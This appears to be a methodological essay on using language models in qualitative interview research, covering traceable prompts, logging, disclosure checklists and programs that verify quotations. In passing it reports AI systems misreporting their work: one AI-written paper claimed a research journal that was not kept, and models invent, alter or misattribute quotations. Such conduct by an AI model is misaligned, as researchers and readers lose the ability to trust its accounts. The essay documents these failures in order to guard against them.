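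Another response, *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in February and also opposes a categorical ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns, including those about meaning-making and the environment, but denies that they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh would ask who holds epistemic authority, meaning who decides what counts as a finding, and would distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. Researchers can apply this distinction by checking why a finding is in the paper. If "loss of control" is there only because a model proposed it, the model led that part of the analysis.

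Goh argues that a model can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive itself. In the classroom study, the model counted as evidence for an argument a personal anecdote from a pupil that the human analysts had dismissed. By Goh's account, the model was right, and the disagreement made the researchers reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the example doesn't depend on the model having interpreted the anecdote, because an unexpected label was enough to send the researchers back to the data.

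De Paoli rejects the question of whether a machine can really understand. He follows Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced "Can machines think?" with a test of how a machine performs. De Paoli argues that researchers should study the human and the model working together, and ask whether their results come close enough to a human analyst's. A poor result may then be the fault of the procedure. He also thinks critics make too much of models' opacity, because people trust aeroplanes without knowing how they work.

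The aeroplane comparison leaves out that people came to trust aeroplanes through records of which flights arrived and which didn't. Themes have no comparable outcome to record. Judging whether a model is "close enough to a human analyst" also requires a human analysis for comparison, which a new study usually lacks, and De Paoli himself expects competent analysts to differ.

A model's themes can also resemble the published ones yet differ in a way that matters to reflexive researchers. In his re-analysis, De Paoli matched the two sets of themes mostly by their labels. Braun and Clarke distinguish a topic summary, such as "good experiences in healthcare", which a researcher could write before reading any data, from a theme built around a shared meaning, such as "validation of my personhood". One of the model's themes, "Support Systems and Community", looks like a topic summary, although some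 of the labels in the published analysis, such as "Support for children", do too. De Paoli doesn't claim that his system did better than the original researchers. His approach is a sound way to compare procedures, but it answers the interpretation objection only for people who already accept that an analysis should be judged by its results.

### Questioning the data through dialogue

Nguyen-Trung and Friese think both enthusiasts and critics have been testing models on the wrong task. In Glessmer's summary, they argue that people code because they can't hold a whole dataset in mind at once. A model works differently, so there is little point in making it imitate this workaround. A chatbot asked to code a dataset produces text that looks like coding, but it may not have coded the dataset.

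They would have the researcher question the data through the model instead. The model supplies summaries, quotations and contrasting views, and the researcher works out how and why they matter. A pattern becomes a theme only when the researcher decides it is meaningful. In the rota study, the researcher might ask how nurses talk about fairness, then who disagrees, then what the unhappy day nurses have in common with the unhappy night nurses. The researcher's knowledge of the hospital would shape each question. This keeps the researcher more involved than a single request for a finished analysis.

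The method doesn't show whether an answer covers the whole dataset. If the model answers the question about fairness by citing five nurses, the researcher can look up all five without learning anything about the other 19. A coded dataset at least shows which transcripts and passages have no code, but a conversation leaves no such record. The argument also assumes that the model can draw on the whole dataset, but the software may have passed on only part of it.

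Nguyen-Trung and Friese ask researchers to check throughout whether an answer is grounded in the data and whether it overlooks tensions or contrary cases. But to find an overlooked case, researchers have to read the transcripts, which is much of the work the conversation was meant to replace. The order of work also matters. In Morgan's query-based analysis, a related method, the researcher develops themes in conversation with the model and then examines the supporting quotations. By then the model already has a theme to fit quotations to, and Morgan acknowledges that models can return quotations that don't exist.

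A researcher could close much of the gap by putting each question to each transcript separately and recording all 24 answers, including "nothing relevant". That would show what had been covered, but the method would then be close to coding again. Glessmer sees a more modest use in finding a remark that the researcher half remembers. This is a good place to start with dialogue, because the researcher already has some idea of what the answer should be. Glessmer is much warier of summaries, because a plausible one is easy to accept under time pressure.

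### Why success in one kind of study does not transfer

Even researchers who accept models in principle need evidence about the particular task. Ernst and Treude argue that claims about automating qualitative analysis are based on a narrow set of successes, most of which involve applying fixed labels to short, self-contained pieces of text. In one study they describe, six models did ten labelling tasks. On tasks that needed little context, such as checking whether a value in a program suited its name, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They did much worse when they had to infer causes.

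Ernst and Treude give two reasons why interpretation is harder. First, a single contrary case can overturn an explanation. If a researcher thinks that nurses feel they don't belong because they can't control their shifts, one nurse who lost control of her shifts but feels closer to her team than ever may matter more than thirty passages that fit. That importance is lost if a model treats her remark as just one more coded segment. Second, the clue to a passage often lies outside it. If Nurse 11 says, "After the Christmas business you just sign," a model may code this as acceptance, but a researcher who knows that managers disciplined two nurses over Christmas leave will interpret it differently.

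Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, are more optimistic. They think current models suit qualitative work because they take context into account, and they suggest using them to propose rival readings and search for contrary cases. The two positions can be reconciled. A contrary case that a model finds is useful because the researcher can read and judge it, but a report that there are none is worth little, since the model may have overlooked some.

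Ernst and Treude also found 250 papers with qualitative coding in the 2025 proceedings of three computing conferences, only seven of which reported using generative AI for the analysis. Three of the seven were studies of how researchers might use such models, three used models to apply existing labels, and one used a model to select videos. None used a model for inductive thematic analysis. Their scan can't show how common the practice is, partly because established software now has AI features that authors may not mention.

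The scan is a good example of a task to give to a model. ChatGPT labelled each paper by whether the study had used a language model to code data, and it had to supply a quotation and its location for every "yes" or "maybe". A researcher then read every flagged passage. For the remaining papers, a researcher read the methods section to see what software the study had used, which could reveal anything ChatGPT had missed.

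The health review by Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues seems to contradict Ernst and Treude, because it found models strongest in inductive work. In one of the reviewed studies, models matched 71% of the human themes in an inductive analysis but only 50% to 58% in a deductive one. The findings probably seem to conflict because the measures differ. Two analyses can easily find the same broad theme, such as "communication problems", but disagree about many of the passages under it, so matching themes is weak evidence that a model has coded the passages well. In the same review, models did much better at deductive content analysis, where the categories are more concrete.

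Results can also differ within a single dataset. In one study from the review, which used Japanese interviews, ChatGPT-4 agreed with human coders on more than 80% of descriptive themes but only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones. Newer models may do better on both, but a researcher should still test a model on the hardest codes in the study, because an average over all codes could hide a failure on the ones that matter most.

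### Choosing task by task

A task is a good candidate for a model if its errors are easy to see and quick to correct. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, doubt that a model saves much time once researchers have checked every output and searched for what it omitted. The search for omissions usually takes longer. At 200 words a minute, reading all 192,000 words of the rota interviews would take 16 hours. Checking 2,000 coded segments at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours.

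These checks take a lot of time, but they don't always cancel the savings. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues mention analyses that were up to 97% faster than human ones. Suppose a manual analysis of the rota interviews took 100 hours and a model reduced that to three, not counting checks. Both checks would bring the total to 36 hours, still almost two thirds less than the manual analysis. The saving would shrink quickly if the researcher had to rebuild the themes. It would also be smaller for someone who planned to read every transcript several times anyway, as reflexive researchers do.

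The table applies this reasoning to six tasks. The costs are rough estimates for the rota study and assume 80 proposed codes with three passages each and a final report containing 200 factual claims. The suggestions are for researchers who accept some use of models. Anyone who accepts the letter's argument would do all six tasks themselves in a reflexive study.

| Task | Likely error | Can a researcher check it? | Cost of checking | Suggestion |
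|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages | Misses remarks in unexpected words | Yes for what the model returns; only reading reveals what it missed | Minutes for the results, 16 hours for the omissions | Use a model, but don't treat the results as complete |
| Applying fixed codes | Applies codes too broadly, especially those about behaviour and relationships | Yes, if the codebook defines each code | 17 hours for all 2,000 segments, under 2 hours for a random 200; omissions cost extra | Use a model for concrete codes; keep those that depend on context |
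| Proposing codes | Offers generic labels and overlooks unusual remarks | Partly: the passages show whether a code has support, but not whether a better one exists | 2 hours for the proposed codes, 16 more to look for missing ones | Code several transcripts by hand first, then compare |
| Comparing groups | Reports a difference that the data do not contain | Yes, with a record for every nurse | Up to 16 hours, though one reading can serve several comparisons | Count from checked codes with ordinary software |
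| Building themes | Summarises topics, forces a theory onto the data or ignores contrary cases | Partly: the transcripts can refute the evidence, but the reading itself needs argument | Days | Build the themes yourself; ask a model for rival readings and contrary cases |
| Writing the account | Alters quotations, overstates how many people said something or misdescribes the method | Yes, against the transcripts, the codes and the log | 10 hours at 3 minutes per claim | Write it yourself from checked material |

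## Setting up the analysis so that each claim can be traced

A claim is traceable if a reader can follow it from the published paper to a numbered passage in a transcript, and to the request and reply that connected the two. Suppose the rota paper reports that nurses found it exhausting to switch back to day shifts. A co-author should be able to open the list of passages behind that sentence and read "It's the switching back that finishes me" in Nurse 15's transcript. These links are hard to add later, because a researcher who has only a page of themes must search 24 interviews for evidence and may choose passages that fit the themes.

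Much of the procedure below follows Zupic's *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using Large Language Models in Content Analysis* (2026), a guide for management researchers. The procedure is suited to finding and coding passages. In Zupic's workflow, people make any claims about what a participant really meant.

### Number the text and mark the speakers

Before giving the transcripts to any model, researchers can run a short script that numbers every turn of speech and marks who is speaking. The label 15-042 then always means turn 42 of Nurse 15's interview. Researchers can also number paragraphs or sentences, but turns keep questions and answers apart, and only very long answers need splitting. If each nurse speaks about 100 times, the study has about 2,400 segments to code.

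Numbering the turns lets a script catch invented references and wrong speakers. The script will flag a model's citation if it refers to turn 212 of an interview that has 200 turns, or if it gives turn 3-042 as the source of Nurse 20's words when that turn belongs to another speaker. The script takes about an hour to write. Checking the speaker labels against the recordings takes longer, but it matters because numbering doesn't correct mistakes in the transcript.

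Translation adds a step to tracing a claim back to what a speaker said. In Beck, Cucinella and colleagues' *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), five groups of stroke survivors, clinicians and engineers designed aids for everyday tasks. The team translated the Spanish transcripts into English with DeepL, then verified every quotation a model extracted. The quotations matched the translation word for word, but that doesn't guarantee they matched what the speakers said, and a researcher had checked the translation of only one group's discussion. Numbering the passages in the original transcripts before translating them would let a reader compare each quotation with the Spanish.

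### Decide what to do with the interviewer's words

Most of the errors that Hill and colleagues found were researchers' remarks coded as patients' views. Deleting the interviewer's turns prevents that error, but many answers mean little without the question. If Nurse 9 says "Every week, more or less", she may be describing how often she swaps shifts or how often she thinks of resigning.

For most interviews it is better to keep the questions, mark them as context, and have a script reject any code attached to an interviewer's turn. Keeping the questions also lets readers see when a nurse merely agreed with someone else's wording. If the interviewer asks "Did you feel abandoned?" and the nurse says "I suppose so", the code "felt abandoned" has some support, but the interviewer chose the word "abandoned". Including the questions does make requests longer. If interviewers did a quarter of the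 talking, their turns would add 48,000 words to the nurses' 144,000. Deleting the questions makes more sense for a survey in which everyone answered the same one, because the prompt can state it once.

### Send one document and one step per request

Zupic recommends a new chat for every document, since text from an earlier document can affect the reply. Separate requests also prevent a model from skipping whole interviews, as De Paoli's stepwise re-analysis showed. Separating the steps of the analysis lets a researcher correct the codes before a model builds on them.

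Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, split the work even further. They had interviewed 20 members of hospital advisory councils about AI in health care and used Gemini 2.5 Pro in three modules:

1. The model received one participant response at a time and coded the points, arguments, conditions or emotions in it. This produced 1,242 codes.
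2. It received all the codes and merged similar ones into a draft codebook of 16.
3. It received the refined codebook and proposed themes. The team ran this module several times to get alternative structures, then chose among them.

The researchers reviewed the output of every module. Their design makes it hard for the model to overlook a response, but a response can lose its meaning when separated from the rest of the interview. Nurse 11's "After the Christmas business you just sign" may depend on something she said twenty minutes earlier. Small requests also repeat the instructions more often. With a 1,500-word codebook, sending one interview per request adds 36,000 words to the rota study, while sending one turn per request adds 3.6 million, almost 19 times the length of the interviews. One interview per request is the better default here.

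Whatever the size of the request, a model that processes the interviews separately will give one idea several names, such as "cut off on nights" and "isolated from colleagues". These codes then have to be merged, which can lose the link between a final code and the interviews. In Stein and colleagues' study, each final code replaced 78 initial ones on average. To preserve the link, Ornelas and colleagues have the model return two tables when it merges codes. One lists each new code with the codes it combines, and the other lists each original code with its replacement. A script can then confirm that every original code appears exactly once in the second table, and a researcher can undo a bad merge.

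### Demand a quotation and a number for every code

*Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (Yu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the wording of this demand matters. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to analyse 11 interviews with cancer patients in Shanghai and 219 online comments. Their first prompt asked for two "key quotes or phrases" per theme. In a pilot on 20 comments, this wording allowed the models to paraphrase, which made the quotations difficult to verify. The team then revised the prompt to require "exactly 2 verbatim quotes" in a fixed layout. Two researchers later reviewed the output against the data, and the team dropped any quotation it couldn't find.

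The word "verbatim" was an improvement, but asking for "exactly 2" quotations encourages a model to invent a second when it has found only one. "Up to two" would avoid this. Beck and colleagues' prompt used both kinds of wording, requesting the 10 most important considerations behind each design but a "maximum of 5" from the patient. Yu and colleagues also put all 11 interviews into one document and asked for themes, subthemes, quotations and explanations together. Labels from P01 to P11 helped them check who had said what, but couldn't ensure that the models used every interview.

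Researchers should ask the model for both the turn number and the quotation, because a mismatch between them exposes an error in either. If the model gave only the turn number and a script copied the words from the transcript, there would be no misquotation, but a wrong number would make the script copy the wrong passage without any sign of the error. The quotation should also be one continuous passage. Zupic's sample prompt, written for analysing academic papers, lets the model join relevant sections with an ellipsis. In an interview, this could produce a spliced sentence like the one De Paoli's re-analysis returned.

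Requiring quotations makes the output longer and can't establish that a quotation supports its code. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) describes a program for thematic analysis of Reddit posts. After every request, the program searches for each quotation in the original post and discards it if it isn't there. Eighteen researchers tested the program, and one still objected that "the code was fine, but the quote I felt didn't align." The participants finished their analyses of 30 posts in about 33 minutes, but one expert said she would probably spend a week checking for a real study.

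### Allow "no code applies"

Zupic tells the model to return "N/A" when the text lacks the requested information. Without this option, a model that must give every passage a code will attach the nearest one, even if it fits poorly. Requiring a row for every turn, including those without a code, also helps because a missing row then shows that the model skipped a turn.

The model may use the "none" option too often. A researcher who reads only the coded passages won't notice this, so some of the "none" rows need checking too. A complete set of rows is also weaker evidence of a thorough analysis than it seems, because a model can write "none" beside a turn it has barely taken into account.

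### A weak request and a traceable one

A weak request for the rota study might read: "Here are 24 interviews with nurses about a new rota. Identify the main themes, compare day and night nurses, and give three quotations for each theme." This can produce output such as: "Many night nurses felt invisible. As Nurse 15 put it, 'I feel like a ghost in this hospital.'" The reader can't tell how many nurses "many" refers to or where to look for the quotation.

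A traceable request covers much less:

> The text below is the interview with Nurse 15. Every turn has a number. Use the interviewer's turns to understand the answers, but do not code them. Take each of the nurse's turns in order. Apply a code from the codebook only if the turn meets that code's definition. For each code, give the turn number and copy the supporting words exactly, as one continuous passage of up to 25 words. Add a reason of up to 12 words. If no code applies, write NONE. Do not summarise, compare or suggest themes.

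The output might begin like this:

| Turn | Code | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-042 | Tiring changeovers | "It's the switching back that finishes me" | Changing back to days wears her out |
| 15-044 | NONE | | |
| 15-046 | Felt consulted | "They sent a form round before Christmas" | Management wanted her opinion |

The last row is wrong, but a researcher can now see why in a few seconds, because its reason includes a motive the nurse never gave.

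The model's reason shows what a reader would have to assume to accept the code, though it doesn't record how the model chose it. In Ornelas and colleagues' example, GPT-4 justified its codes for the remark about false empathy by saying that learning occurs when someone perceives a leader as inauthentic, but the engineer hadn't mentioned learning. The study was about observational learning and its prompt design includes its theoretical concepts, so the idea may well have come from the prompt. The rota prompt should therefore leave out what the researcher expects to find, and preferably which shift the nurse works.

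### Fix the prompt, the model and the settings

Researchers need to revise a prompt on a few documents before they use it on the rest. Zupic suggests testing it in a chat window first, then on 10 to 20 documents through the API. After that, the wording should stay fixed. If it changes, the researcher should rerun the analysis on every interview, because a difference between early and late interviews may otherwise come from the prompt. Fixing the prompt also stops a researcher from adjusting it until the findings look right.

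The pilot should resemble the real material. Yu and colleagues tested their prompt on short online comments, then also used it on interviews, which are harder to analyse. For the rota study, material from two day nurses and two night nurses would be a reasonable pilot.

Beck and colleagues added a comparison with human work. They developed their prompt on Group B's transcript. Two authors then followed the same instructions by hand, one for Group A and the other for Group C, before looking at the model's answers. Their lists and the model's overlapped on many points but differed in emphasis. The team judged the match good enough and relied on the model for the other three groups. Of those three, only Groups D and E had not been used to develop the prompt.

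They also limited the model to extraction rather than asking it for themes. This made the output much easier to check, though extraction still involved some judgement. A genuine quotation shows that a group discussed balance on a bicycle, but not that balance was among its ten "most important" considerations.

Requiring a fixed output format lets a script process the model's replies. Many researchers use JSON, a text format with named fields, and have the script reject any reply that doesn't follow the format. A correctly formatted reply can still contain an invented quotation, so the view Zupic cites, that JSON also limits hallucination, seems optimistic.

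The model's name should include the exact release. Stein and colleagues used "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05" and also reported their settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. They set it at 0.2 for coding, 0.3 for merging and 0.6 for themes, where they wanted variety. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike, which is useful for coding, but a model can still make the same mistake every time. Even identical settings don't guarantee identical replies, and a provider may withdraw the model.

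### Log every request and reply

Zupic proposes storing a unique ID, the prompt version, the model version, the settings, the time and the unedited reply for each request. This log exposes false accounts of the procedure and preserves evidence that later steps would remove. A program that discards unverifiable quotations, such as DeTAILS, should keep a list of them, because the share it discards directly measures how often the model misquoted the dataset being analyzed.

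A few lines of code can write the log. Protecting it takes more work because it contains the interviews and so needs the same security as the transcripts.

How much a researcher can log depends on the means of access:

| Record | Chat page | API | AI features in qualitative software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Often a product name only; the service may switch models | Named in each request | Depends on the program, which may not name the model |
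| Settings | Mostly hidden | Chosen and logged | Often hidden |
| Full prompt | The user's words, without the provider's standing instructions | Everything the researcher sends | The program may add instructions of its own |
| Unedited reply | Saved by hand | Saved by a script | The program may keep only the resulting codes |
| Link from code to passage | Only through turn numbers | Through turn numbers and a script | Often built in |

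An API is the best choice for logging, and qualitative software is often the most convenient for reading passages in context. A researcher can combine them by importing the checked codes into the software. A chat page is workable for a small study, but with 24 interviews the researcher has to open 24 new chats for every step, then copy and save each one by hand. Some services carry information over from earlier conversations into new chats unless the user turns that feature off.

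The boundaries aren't strict. Stein and colleagues worked in Google AI Studio, a developer web page that shows the model version and settings. Beck and colleagues used Copilot, as Jowsey and colleagues had, but could report that it was running GPT-5.5 in "Think Deeper" mode.

### What a paper should disclose

Many published studies leave out these details. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025. Three quarters (56) reported no settings, 34 did not say whether the researchers had used an API, a web page or a local model, and 13% gave no details of their prompts. One study named its tool only as ATLAS.ti with AI. Nearly all (97%) included some human verification, but a reader can't judge the value of that verification without knowing what people checked.

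Kempny and colleagues note that many journals now require a general declaration of AI use, which doesn't meet the needs of qualitative research. The closest thing to a common standard is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. Under GUIDE-LLM, researchers report the exact model, when and how they accessed it, the settings, any memory between sessions, the exact prompts and how they changed, and who validated the output and how. Its developers recommend filling it in during the study, which is sensible because researchers can't look up afterwards which model a chat page was using on a given date.

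GUIDE-LLM isn't specific to interviews. It has no item on how researchers divided the transcripts or treated the interviewer's words, and it makes conversation transcripts optional. *COREQ+LLM*, an extension of a checklist that interview researchers have used since 2007, should fit better. Its planned domains include how context is handled across sessions and the role and qualifications of the people operating the model. The project has consulted 141 experts but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published a final checklist.

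*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to ask for clarification when a paper says only that a model helped with a task. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) includes a scale for how precisely a paper identifies its model. "GPT" scores 1, "GPT-4o-mini" scores 2, and a full release name such as "gpt-4-1106-preview" scores 3. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) suggests tracking changes to codes and themes, which would show where a person overruled the model.

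For the rota study, the difference between a vague disclosure and a useful one might look like this:

| Subject | Too vague | Enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "We used ChatGPT" | Provider, exact release, settings, means of access and dates |
| Task | "AI assisted the analysis" | The model applied a fixed codebook; the researcher built the themes |
| Text supplied | "The interviews" | One transcript per request, with the interviewer's questions as context only |
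| Prompt | "A structured prompt" | Full prompt and codebook, with earlier versions and the reasons for changes |
| Checking | "We verified the output" | Who checked which quotations and codes, how many failed, and what happened to them |
| Records | "Available on request" | Scripts and a redacted log, or the reason for withholding them |

Researchers often can't publish the full log, because it would reveal what the nurses said about their employer. They can still publish the prompts, the scripts and one redacted interview with its coded output. They can also let an independent colleague inspect the rest under the team's confidentiality rules.

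## Checking quotations against the source

If a model gives a turn number with every quotation, a short program can compare all 300 of the rota study's quotations with the transcripts in seconds, though most of the work is deciding what counts as a match. The program should be ordinary software, because a language model that can invent a quotation can also falsely report having checked one.

### A matching procedure

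1. Make a working copy of the transcripts and the quotations in which capitals become lower case, runs of spaces become one space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes become plain ones.
2. Search for the whole quotation in the turn that the model cited. If it isn't there, search the rest of that interview and then the other 23.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for the parts. They must appear in the same turn and in the same order.
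4. If there is still no match, find the most similar passage and score it by edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.
5. Compare the speaker and interview with those the model named, and reject any match in an interviewer's turn.
6. Show a person the quotation, its code and the surrounding passage, and ask whether the passage supports the code.

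What the checking program ignores can change the results a great deal. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions about four American clinical guidelines and to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines character for character, but 69% passed once the program ignored case and small differences in formatting. Researchers who report a share of verbatim quotations should therefore state what their program ignored. Standardising punctuation is safer than deleting it, because without the comma "No, more nights" would match "No more nights", which means the opposite.

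A similarity score doesn't show whether a change to a quotation is harmless or serious. Suppose a nurse says "I don't feel safe on nights" and the model returns "I do feel safe on nights". This deletes three of the 27 characters, so the two sentences are 89% similar but mean opposite things. "Switching back to days is exhausting" keeps much more of what Nurse 15 meant, but shares only two words with what she said. The score is useful for finding the right passage, but a person should then compare the two versions.

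*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system in which a model judges how new a research paper's ideas are, scores words instead of characters. Its similarity ratio is

2 × matching words / total words in both texts

For Nurse 15's sentence and the altered version, this gives 2 × 2 / (7 + 6), or 31%. The system counts a fragment as found if at least 60% of its words match. That is too lenient for interviews, because the reversed remark about safety shares five of its six words with the original. But *OpenNovelty* handles failures well by withdrawing any finding against a paper's novelty that lacks a verified quotation. In the rota study, a code whose quotation fails could similarly be left out of all counts until someone finds real evidence for it.

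Ellipses need their own step because similarity scores handle them badly. *RELIC* (2022), which links literary scholars' claims to the passages they quote, gives the example of a scholar who shortened a sentence from *Heart of Darkness*. Approximate matching alone missed the quotation, but a search for the longest series of words shared by the two versions, in the same order, found it. In De Paoli's re-analysis, GPT-4o shortened a sentence without marking the cut, and this method would find that sentence too.

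A quotation shortened with an ellipsis can match the source and still misrepresent it. Zhang and colleagues accept such a quotation if at least two fragments of ten or more characters occur in the source in order. Suppose Nurse 7 says, "The rota is fair on paper, but it isn't fair to people with children." The quotation "The rota is fair … to people with children" would pass, even though it reverses the nurse's meaning. A person should therefore check every quotation that contains an ellipsis against the full sentence.

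### What a program can and cannot settle

An ordinary program can check whether a quotation appears in the transcript, where it appears and which speaker label it carries, but it can't detect errors in the transcript. If the transcriber typed "now" where Nurse 6 said "not", the quotation will still match, and the mistake can be found only by checking the recording.

Checking translated quotations requires a bilingual reader. For *Exploring public health equity in digital access*, a study based on focus groups in Arabic, a bilingual expert compared the English transcripts with the Arabic ones. A different bilingual researcher then translated the main quotations back into Arabic to see whether they had kept their meaning and emotional tone.

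The program also can't determine whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it, and this is now the larger problem for some models. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the matching check, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one example, the model wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommended the aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks.

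Another model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, though it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. Most of the failures were incomplete quotations rather than invented facts. When the judge searched the guideline sections given to Claude Opus 5 for further evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most models also did better when the prompt required the quotations to support every point in the sentence, so a coding prompt should include that instruction. Interviews are probably harder to copy and interpret than the guidelines, which are edited prose.

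Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, which make a useful checklist for the person who reads the passages:

| Failure | What it would look like in the rota study |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "Felt consulted", on a passage that mentions only a form |
| Inflated strength | "Exhausted by nights", when the nurse said she was "a bit tired" |
| Inflated scope | "Night nurses distrust managers", from one nurse's remark about one manager |
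| Association turned into cause | "The rota caused poor sleep", when the nurse said only that she began sleeping badly that spring |

Additions were by far the most common type for every model.

### The rota study's 300 quotations

Suppose the matching program and a person's review of the near matches give these results:

| Result | Quotations | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Matches, with the right speaker | 276 | Checks whether the passage supports the code |
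| Altered | 15 | Restores the nurse's words, then checks the code again |
| Wrong speaker | 6 | Corrects the name and repeats any comparison that used the quotation |
| Absent from every transcript | 3 | Deletes it and looks for other evidence for the claim |

The error rate is 1% if only absent quotations count (3/300), 3% if wrong speakers count too (9/300), and 8% if altered quotations also count (24/300). All three are correct, so the paper should publish the four counts and let readers calculate the rate they need. These are error rates for the model's output. The published paper should contain none of the 24 errors, because the researcher has corrected or removed them.

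Restoring the original words of a quotation does not always correct the analysis. A model may have applied the code "exhaustion" because its altered version contained the word "exhausting". Removing an invented quotation may also leave a theme without support.

### How much a clean sample proves

Researchers often check only some of the quotations and report that they found no errors. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the sample. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

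upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who reported operations without complications estimate the limit as about 3/n for samples of more than 30. The University of York's *single event*, a page of statistical guidance, uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. This is the convention for a two-sided interval and gives slightly higher limits.

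| Checks without an error | Upper limit | Shortcut (3/n) | Two-sided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| 79 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows match the sizes of De Paoli's sample and of Hill and colleagues' check of Claude 4 Sonnet, neither of which found an invented quotation. De Paoli reports a margin of error of plus or minus 20 percentage points. That is roughly the margin for a sample of 21 when the true rate could be near 50%, so it is wider than necessary for a sample with no fabrications.

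The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but they often cluster, as Copilot's did in Jowsey and colleagues' study. In the rota study, if the software failed to pass Nurse 15's transcript to the model, all her quotations could be wrong while everyone else's were right. A sample of 79 quotations from four nurses is therefore much weaker evidence than 79 spread across all 24.

If the program checks all 300 quotations and every one matches, the share of unmatched quotations in this study is exactly zero. The 1% limit in the last row applies only to the share the same procedure might produce with new interviews of the same kind.

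Sampling is a poor way to find rare fabrications. If three of the 300 quotations are invented, a random sample of 30 will miss all three 73% of the time, and even a sample of 150 will miss them 12% of the time. A program should check all 300, since checking the rest takes almost no extra effort.

Sampling makes more sense for checking whether quotations support the claims, because a person has to judge each one. A sample of 59 quotations with no errors brings the upper limit on the error rate below 5%, and a sample of 299 brings it below 1%. At two minutes per quotation, the smaller sample takes about two hours and the larger about ten. Someone should still read every quotation used in the published paper in its original context, since there are usually only a few dozen.

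### Two cases from 2026

Sadki (2026), in *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a check that stopped two reports on the day they were due to go out. Sadki runs the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers and analyses their writing with a largely automated system. On 28 July 2026 the system had finished both reports, which were about a course on gender in emergencies. One of them covered 323 health professionals. A script called verify_quotes compared every quotation with the original course files, character by character. It couldn't match 17 of them, and the system is built so that no report goes out after a failed check.

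It took an hour to find out why the script had flagged the 17 quotations. Fourteen were verbatim, but the script had failed to match them because the reports placed the participant's details inside the quotation block, the data files doubled every quotation mark, and one participant had typed formatting symbols into her own text. The model had altered the other three, tidying a stray space and smoothing a phrase. The team corrected the script, added tests for these cases, restored the original text of the three altered quotations and released the reports.

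Sadki doesn't say how many quotations the two reports contained, so the case gives no error rate. It does show that a checker can be wrong more often than the model it checks, at least among the quotations it flags. A team that sees many false alarms may start to override the checker. Wrongly accepted quotations are more dangerous because nobody will investigate them. Researchers can test for both faults by running the checker on a few quotations they know to be genuine, altered, attributed to the wrong speaker or invented.

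The second case is an experiment in which an AI wrote a whole paper from 48 interviews in four London boroughs. A human author published it with a commentary disclosing its errors, which Causal Map's *Author Response to Reviewers* (2026) lists. The AI put "limitations for young people" in quotation marks, but those exact words were not in Interview 26. It also attributed "being out and about" to Interview 13 when the phrase came from Interview 35. A matching program would have caught both the inexact quotation and the wrong attribution.

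Checking quotations against the source would not have caught the paper's other errors. The paper said the AI had kept a research journal, but the AI had not maintained it as claimed. The paper also reported 16 participants in each of the four boroughs, which makes 64 instead of 48. The author missed this error, which a GPT model acting as a reviewer flagged.

Model reviewers were less reliable on another point. The author's commentary wrongly said that the paper claimed a "systematic" search for contrary cases, when the paper had called it "deliberate". Three AI reviewers repeated the mistake, which they could have caught by checking the paper. The author left the quotation errors in place because the experiment was meant to show the AI's output as written, a reason that an ordinary study doesn't have.

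### Genuine quotations that still mislead

A quotation can match the source exactly and still mislead because of the text around it. In *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care*, a participant said "you can only move forward, can't you?" and a model described this as "quiet resignation". The researchers read the wider transcript, decided the description overstated the emotion, and dropped it.

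If a quotation could be read in several ways, the researcher can ask the speaker what they meant. In *Norwegian food system actors' perspectives on participating in a cross-sector research partnership*, the team sent 13 participants their quotations and transcripts to make sure the quotations represented their views. This can catch misreadings that no outsider would notice, but in a study like the rota one, a nurse who sees her criticism of a manager in print may ask to soften it.

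Accurate quotations can also mislead through selection. If four nurses dislike the rota and 20 are content, a paper that quotes only the four can misrepresent the group. Some studies publish their rule for choosing quotations. *Teaching clinical reasoning in medical education* chose quotations that reflected what several participants at both of the universities it studied had said, and avoided outlying views. A published rule lets readers judge the selection, but this one would exclude contrary cases that might overturn a theme, so the paper needs to report those cases separately.

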